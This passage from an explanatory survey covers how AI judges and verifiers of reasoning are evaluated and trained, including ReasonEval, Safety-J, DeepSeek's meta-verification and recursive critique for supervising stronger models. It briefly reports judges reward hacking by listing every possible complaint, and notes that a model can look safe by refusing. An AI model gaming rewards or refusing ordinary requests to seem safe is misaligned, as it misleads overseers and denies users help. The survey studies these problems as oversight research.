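| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 60.1 |
| ReasonEval-34B | 79.1% | 48.4% | 60.5 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% | 66.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 89.0% | 49.8% | 68.8 |

Gemini scored 68.8, the highest of any model. o1-mini matched that score but was run on only a small part of the test. Three volunteers scored 83.8 on a sample of 450 items.

The two ReasonEval models have nearly the same overall score, which doesn't show how differently they judge steps. The 7B version accepts almost every step, while the 34B version catches more than twice as many wrong steps but also rejects about one right step in five.

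ReasonEval-7B scored 61.0 on redundant steps, the highest of the open process reward models, which suggests that the neutral label helped. It scored 50.1, no better than guessing, on circular reasoning, which Song and colleagues treat as a special form of redundancy.

The original solutions came from PRM800K, which was also the source of ReasonEval's training data. The shared source may have helped ReasonEval, but it may equally have hurt it if training had taught the model that the unaltered solutions were fine.

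Song and colleagues' labels are also open to question. In one of their examples, a solver has to multiply four terms containing cosines. The solver correctly reduces the problem to a product of sines, wanders off into the formula for a sum of sines, and then announces the right answer, 1/8, with no derivation. Song and colleagues mark every step of the detour as wrong, and ReasonEval-7B gave the first four a validity between 0.67 and 0.79. Three of those four steps state the formula and apply it correctly. They are true and useless, which in ReasonEval's terms makes them redundant, not invalid. The first false calculation comes in the next step, where ReasonEval's score drops to 0.49, and the unexplained 1/8 gets 0.06. (ReasonEval does make a real mistake earlier, giving 0.21 to a correct step.)

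One example can't show how common such disagreements are, and volunteers who checked a tenth of the dataset approved over 92% of the alterations. The catch rate was also low on errors that nobody planted, so the finding doesn't depend only on Song and colleagues' labels. *R-PRM* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests ReasonEval-7B on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 model-written solutions in which experts had marked the first mistake. ReasonEval-7B located between 26% and 36% of the mistakes, depending on the source of the problems. Its average F1 was 41.0, against 73.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a newer model of the same size, and 87.9 for o1-mini.

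### PRISM: retraining ReasonEval to accept less

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) traces the leniency partly to the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct, because even a failed solution usually starts with correct steps. A model that learns to label each step separately can do well on such data by favouring the label "correct".

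Their method, PRISM, trains on pairs instead. Each pair has the same problem and the same earlier steps, followed by one good next step and one bad one. If r⁺ and r⁻ are the model's scores for the two, training minimizes

loss = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the good step's lead grows, and calling everything correct earns nothing. Human labels supplied about 26,000 pairs. Agrawal and colleagues made many more by using a later step of the same solution as the bad option. Writing down the final root of an equation may be true, but it is a poor next step if the simplification hasn't happened yet. That is close to a miracle step, so these pairs plausibly teach the model to object to unexplained jumps. Training moves from easy pairs to hard ones.

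The retrained ReasonEval-7B accepted 61.7% of the wrong steps in Song and colleagues' test, down from about 79%. It also rejected 13.6% of the right ones, up from 4.5%, and its overall score rose from 60.0 to 62.3.

Agrawal and colleagues argue that this is a good tradeoff when the judge picks the best of many solutions. Suppose half the candidates are sound, and a judge accepts all of those and 60% of the rest. The chosen solution then has a 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 62.5% chance of being sound, and generating more candidates doesn't help. A judge whose only mistake is rejecting some sound solutions still finds a sound one if it sees enough candidates.

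The tradeoff is worse for someone checking a single solution. If false alarms were independent, the chance of at least one in a sound ten-step solution would rise from 37% under the old rate to 77% under the new one. Most wrong steps would still go undetected.

### Newer models, as solvers and as judges

The maths models that Xia and colleagues graded are weak by current standards, but stronger ones also produced false positives. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that human checkers found sound reasoning behind only 49.6% of 117 right answers to competition problems. They found it behind none of the 13 right answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

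Mang and colleagues tested leading models of 2025 on 32 questions where their small model's correct answers had all come from unsound reasoning. The reasoning was wrong in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude 4 Sonnet's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. They had chosen the questions because they were prone to this, so the rates should be lower on ordinary problems. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that the gap between correct answers and sound reasoning narrows for the largest and best models.

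Judging has improved less evenly. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) gave nine reasoning models solutions with correct answers but corrupted reasoning. Some solutions had steps missing or out of order, some used circular arguments, and some relied on facts not given in the question. The models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems themselves. When asked to judge the flawed solutions, o1 detected 25.2% of them, GPT-5 detected 51.6%, and Claude Fable 5, the best judge, detected 83.4%. Process reward models failed in similar ways.

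A group of 195 American adults noticed 74.5% of the flaws, but they saw only grade-school problems, while the models also judged solutions to harder ones. The people were close to chance on solutions with a missing step, and all the models did poorly on those too. Many teachers would accept a skipped line in an easy problem, so differences in strictness may explain part of the shortfall.

The same doubt applies to one of the examples, in which Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The solution states, with much invented jargon, that he must have 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited it with an equation that it never wrote. The solution doesn't derive the answer, but it does check it by noting that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60.

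A further experiment gives stronger evidence that the final answer sways the judge. Sun, Yeo and colleagues took flawed solutions that had fooled four open models and added one to each final answer, leaving the faulty reasoning unchanged. Between 50.5% and 87.3% of the verdicts flipped, depending on the model.

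## Using scored critiques to train and supervise models

Developers can also use critique scores to train a judge. In *SAFETY-J*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) did this with MetaCritique's scores. Their judge, Safety-J, has 7 billion parameters and works in English and Chinese. It reads a request and a chatbot's response, labels the response safe or unsafe, and writes a critique.

### The Safety-J loop

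Liu and colleagues collected 19,030 requests and responses, with safety labels that people had assigned or checked. Two open models wrote the critiques, Llama3-70B in English and Qwen-72B-Chat in Chinese. Both saw the label before they wrote. They did the job twice, the second time with an expert's worked example to follow, and each set of critiques produced one version of the judge. The loop then works like this:

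1. Qwen scores both versions' critiques on 300 separate examples, using MetaCritique's precision, recall and F1.
2. Both versions write new critiques for the training data. The higher-scoring version's critiques count as preferred and the other's as rejected.
3. The researchers train the higher-scoring version on these pairs, which makes it more likely to write text like the preferred critiques. The result is the third version.
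4. The best two versions so far go through the same steps, until there are five versions.

Human experts wrote the reference critiques. This removes one weakness of MetaCritique's original test, where GPT-4 wrote them.

The scores rank whole versions of the judge, not individual critiques. If the higher-scoring version's critique wrongly calls a harmless recipe dangerous and the lower-scoring version's critique describes it correctly, training still treats the wrong critique as the better one. The method relies on the higher-scoring version being right more often. Scoring each critique separately would avoid this problem, but measuring recall requires a reference critique, and the experts wrote those for only about 900 evaluation examples.

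The table compares the final Safety-J with other judges, including ShieldLM, another open safety judge that explains its verdicts.

| Judge | English precision | English recall | English F1 | Chinese precision | Chinese recall | Chinese F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-J | 90.2 | 70.7 | 76.0 | 91.3 | 76.6 | 80.0 |
| ShieldLM-7B | 90.5 | 67.4 | 73.4 | 92.1 | 62.8 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.3 | 61.3 | 67.2 | 93.4 | 69.0 | 74.4 |
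| Auto-J-13B | 83.3 | 51.3 | 58.4 | 61.7 | 33.3 | 37.1 |

Safety-J leads mainly because its critiques cover more of the experts' points. Qwen generated the Chinese training critiques and also did the grading, so it might give higher scores to critiques that resemble its own. But Safety-J's lead over GPT-4o is larger in English, where Llama generated the training critiques.

The loop accounts for only part of the improvement. Recall had already risen sharply between the first and second versions, which differ only in the critiques they were trained on, and the loop's first product was the third version. Safety label accuracy improved most on Flames, a difficult Chinese test set, rising from 68.0% with the first version to 74.0% with the last. Accuracy barely changed on three of the five test sets.

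Liu and colleagues also tested whether the critiques help another model write safer answers. Qwen-14B-Chat answered 100 requests from Flames, and human experts judged 42 of the answers safe. When Qwen revised its answers using critiques from ShieldLM, 51 were safe. The number was 61 with critiques from the first version of Safety-J and 78 with critiques from the fifth.

That is a large improvement, but the account of the experiment omits who rated the revised answers and includes no comparison with revisions made without a critique. It also includes no measure of whether the answers were still useful, which matters because a model can make any answer safe by refusing the request.

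### The verdict comes first

Safety-J outputs its label before its critique. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order in training, accuracy fell on all five test sets, by 6.2 points on DiaSafety, an English set, and by 0.2 to 1.7 points on the other four. They suggest that the model learns safety preferences more easily when the label comes first.

Each word a language model writes can depend only on the text before it. Safety-J gives its verdict before its critique, so the critique can't have contributed to the verdict and only justifies it afterward. The training data encourages this, since Llama and Qwen were also explaining labels they already had. When Safety-J gets the label wrong, it will presumably write a justification for the wrong label.

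The critique can still be true and useful. If it says that a response tells the user to mix bleach with ammonia, anyone can check the response. Learning to write critiques also seems to improve the verdicts, because accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.7 points when Liu and colleagues removed the critiques from training. But the critique is better read as a list of claims to check than as a record of how the judge decided.

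Text before the verdict can greatly change it. In another test, experts wrote 100 requests and responses around specific rules. Safety-J labelled 59% of them correctly without the rule in its input and 88% with it.

### Checking the faults that a verifier reports

The Chinese company DeepSeek faced the problem of right verdicts with wrong reasons when it trained a model to grade mathematical proofs. The verifier that Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe reads a problem and a proof, lists the proof's faults and gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a proof with minor errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a fatally flawed one gets 0. At first, the verifier's reward depended on its score and on whether it followed the required format. The score part was

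R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

where s is the expert's score and s′ the verifier's. Suppose an expert gives a proof 0 because it divides by zero. A verifier that also gives 0, but complains about a sign error that doesn't exist, earns the full reward.

The remedy is meta-verification, in which a second model checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. Experts graded a set of the verifier's analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the meta-verifier learned to predict their grades. The verifier's new reward was

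R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

where R_format is 1 if the output has the required format and 0 otherwise, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's grade. Since the terms multiply, the invented sign error now earns nothing if the meta-verifier gives it a 0, even though the score is right.

The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before, so testing only the scores would not have shown the improvement. However, the meta-verifier rated the quality, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it, so ratings by experts would be more convincing.

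Shao and colleagues used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs. When prompted to write a proof and assess it in the same response, the model tended to rate the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore based 76% of its reward on the proof and 24% on its assessment of the proof. For a worthless proof, the model gets 0.24 if it rates the proof worthless and gives good reasons, and 0 if it rates the proof perfect.

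As the proofs improved, people needed longer to label them, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. The verifier analyses each new proof many times. When an analysis reports a fault, several meta-verifications vote on whether it is real. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score survive this vote, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault survives, the proof gets a 1. The researchers discard the rest or send them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and the researchers report that its labels agreed well with expert judgments.

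MetaCritique and meta-verification both check whether the faults a critique reports are real, but MetaCritique uses a reference answer and gives every statement equal weight. Meta-verification needs no reference answer and also checks whether the faults justify the score, so a few true but trivial statements can't offset a wrong score.

The methods differ more in how they look for missed faults. MetaCritique compares the critique with a reference critique, while DeepSeek's process has the verifier check the proof again. If each check had an independent 10% chance of catching a subtle error, 64 checks would all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But if the verifier doesn't understand the error, checking again won't help, and the proof will get a score of 1.

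The final results are better evidence that the verifier works, because human experts marked the proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Its proofs of the fully solved problems had passed all 64 verification attempts. It usually identified the real faults in its proofs of the others.

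### Rewarding critiques that match human ones

Proofs have fairly clear standards, but many judges have to compare things that don't, such as two emails or two pieces of advice. A judge can pick the better of two answers half the time by guessing, so rewarding correct choices also rewards bad reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' critiques with human critiques of the same answers. The judge's critique didn't match the human one for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of a small specialized judge's. Wang and colleagues call these critiques flawed, though some may have made good points that the person left out.

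They then trained judges with this reward:

| Judge's output | Reward |
|---|---|
| Invalid format | −1 |
| Wrong choice | 0 |
| Right choice, critique doesn't match the human one | 1 |
| Right choice, critique matches the human one | 1 + λ |

A critique matches if the F1 score for the overlap between its main points and the human critique's is above 0.5. The size of the bonus depends on λ, which is between 0 and 1. The researchers avoided recall because it tended to lead to reward hacking, where a model raises its reward without doing the task better. For example, a judge could raise its recall by listing every possible complaint.

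Human critiques are expensive, so a second model learned from a limited set of them to predict the reward for other examples. It had to keep learning throughout training. When Wang and colleagues froze it, its accuracy gradually fell as the judge's critiques changed.

A 7-billion-parameter judge trained with the critique bonus averaged 63.4% across seven test sets, compared with 61.6% without it. (The paper reports 64.8%, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) The critiques seem to have improved more than this small gain suggests. When Gemini 2.5 Pro used them to combine two draft answers into a new one, it solved 87.2% of a set of coding problems with critiques from the judge trained with the bonus, and 82.3% with critiques from a judge trained only on choices.

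Wang and colleagues also had models check critiques without seeing a human critique. On 49 labelled examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 73% of the critiques correctly this way, and 92% when it compared their main points with a human critique. GPT-5 mini improved from 49% to 86%. The sample is small, and neither model was specially trained for the task, as DeepSeek's meta-verifier was. But the results suggest a capable model can struggle to check a critique without a human one to compare it with.

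### Is a critique easier to check than to write?

A critique can let a person confirm an error that she would not have found alone. If checking critiques is generally easier than writing them, people could check critiques of a model's work to supervise it even when it outperforms them. If the critiques are also too hard to assess, people could check critiques of those critiques.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) traces the broader idea that checking work is easier than producing it to two 2018 papers. In one, OpenAI researchers proposed having models debate in front of a human judge.

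OpenAI later tested critiques in practice. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) found that critiques written by models helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024), OpenAI trained models to review code. These critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

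Wen and colleagues tested whether the advantage continues when people critique critiques. They recruited 32 graduates and gave them five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. Some people answered a question directly. Others read two answers, critiqued them and gave their own answer. At the next stage, people read two answers and two critiques before answering.

This takes the work of five people. For a fair comparison, the last column gives the accuracy of a vote among people who wrote ordinary critiques, using the same amount of work.

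| Task | Answering directly | Critique | Critique of critiques | Vote among critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Civil-service reasoning | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 77.1% |
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |

Accuracy rose at every stage, people's confidence rose or stayed the same, and the later stages usually took no longer. Critiquing critiques was also 1.6 to 8.8 points more accurate than a vote among five people who answered directly. But it was only 0 to 4 points more accurate than the vote among critics, and a single question is worth 1.6 points. The first round of critique clearly helps, while the evidence for the second is much weaker.

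In the next experiment, the same people supervised models on harder questions. Alone, they answered 43.8% of the maths questions and 34.4% of the English ones correctly, while Qwen2.5-72B scored 63.3% and 65.6%. After reading two of the model's answers, they reached 68.8% and 67.2%. Adding the model's critiques brought them to 70.3% in maths and 64.1% in English, and another layer of critiques to 65.6% and 71.9%. Across this model and a smaller one, people did better than the outputs they reviewed in 10 of 12 cases, usually by a few questions. Extra layers of critiques didn't reliably improve their accuracy.

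Wen and colleagues left out questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. Excluding the second group makes the test easier, because when a model always makes the same mistake, its answers include no correct alternative and its critiques may repeat the mistake. These are also the cases in which people most need to catch the mistake.

When models did the critiquing themselves, they mostly failed to improve on their first answers. After reviewing two wrong answers, Qwen2.5-14B reached the correct answer 1.1% of the time and Gemma 2 9B 13.6%. When one of the two answers was right, the rates were 55.5% and 42.3%. These are small, older models, and DeepSeek's results show that training can produce much better critics.

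### Judges with the same biases

Adding judges helps less if they all make the same mistakes. If three judges all prefer long answers, they can agree and still be wrong. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, January 2026), a survey of models that judge other models' judgments, concludes that stacking such judges has limited value. The models share biases, and the upper layers mostly check whether a judgment is consistent, not whether it is true.

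The survey also describes a system in which a model answered questions, judged its answers and judged its own judgments. Training on the results raised its win rate in a chatbot comparison from 22.9% to 39.4%. But the gains slowed in later rounds, and by the third round the model's bias towards answers in a certain position still limited its progress. Another system used several models to filter out unreliable judgments and improved precision by more than 15% on a test of judges.

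One remedy is a larger and more varied group of judges. This made verdicts more consistent when the order of the answers changed, but did not reliably make them more consistent overall. Silva and colleagues recommend using meta-judging to supplement careful evaluation, and consider human judgment essential for subtle questions and questions of value.

### Judging safety research

Some developers hope to have models do AI safety research, which would require judging ideas that nobody can quickly verify. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which of two research proposals experienced safety researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test kept 92 pairs in which a researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points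 higher than the other.

Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Most others were close to the 50% expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general tests of AI agents. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ±10 points, so the test can't rank most of them reliably.

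Some of the errors look fixable. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of the proposals changed models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its original question, despite being instructed not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs that came from different questions, which implies only about four correct choices among the other 18. When the researchers removed the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. Fable 5 also improved with more reasoning, from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort.

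The human judgments used as the standard are also uncertain. Before discussion, researchers agreed on which proposal for the same question they preferred only 53% of the time, and the test includes only the clearer cases. The labels also record opinions of the proposals rather than the projects' outcomes. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that people had only about ten minutes per proposal and objected that the models couldn't search the web. Both people and models might do better with more time and better tools.

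Models do much better when they can learn from results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to decide what to try next. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert attempts with less than half the computing time, a 2.3-fold advantage with a wide 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. A model judging a proposal in TASTE has no experimental results to help it correct its initial judgment.
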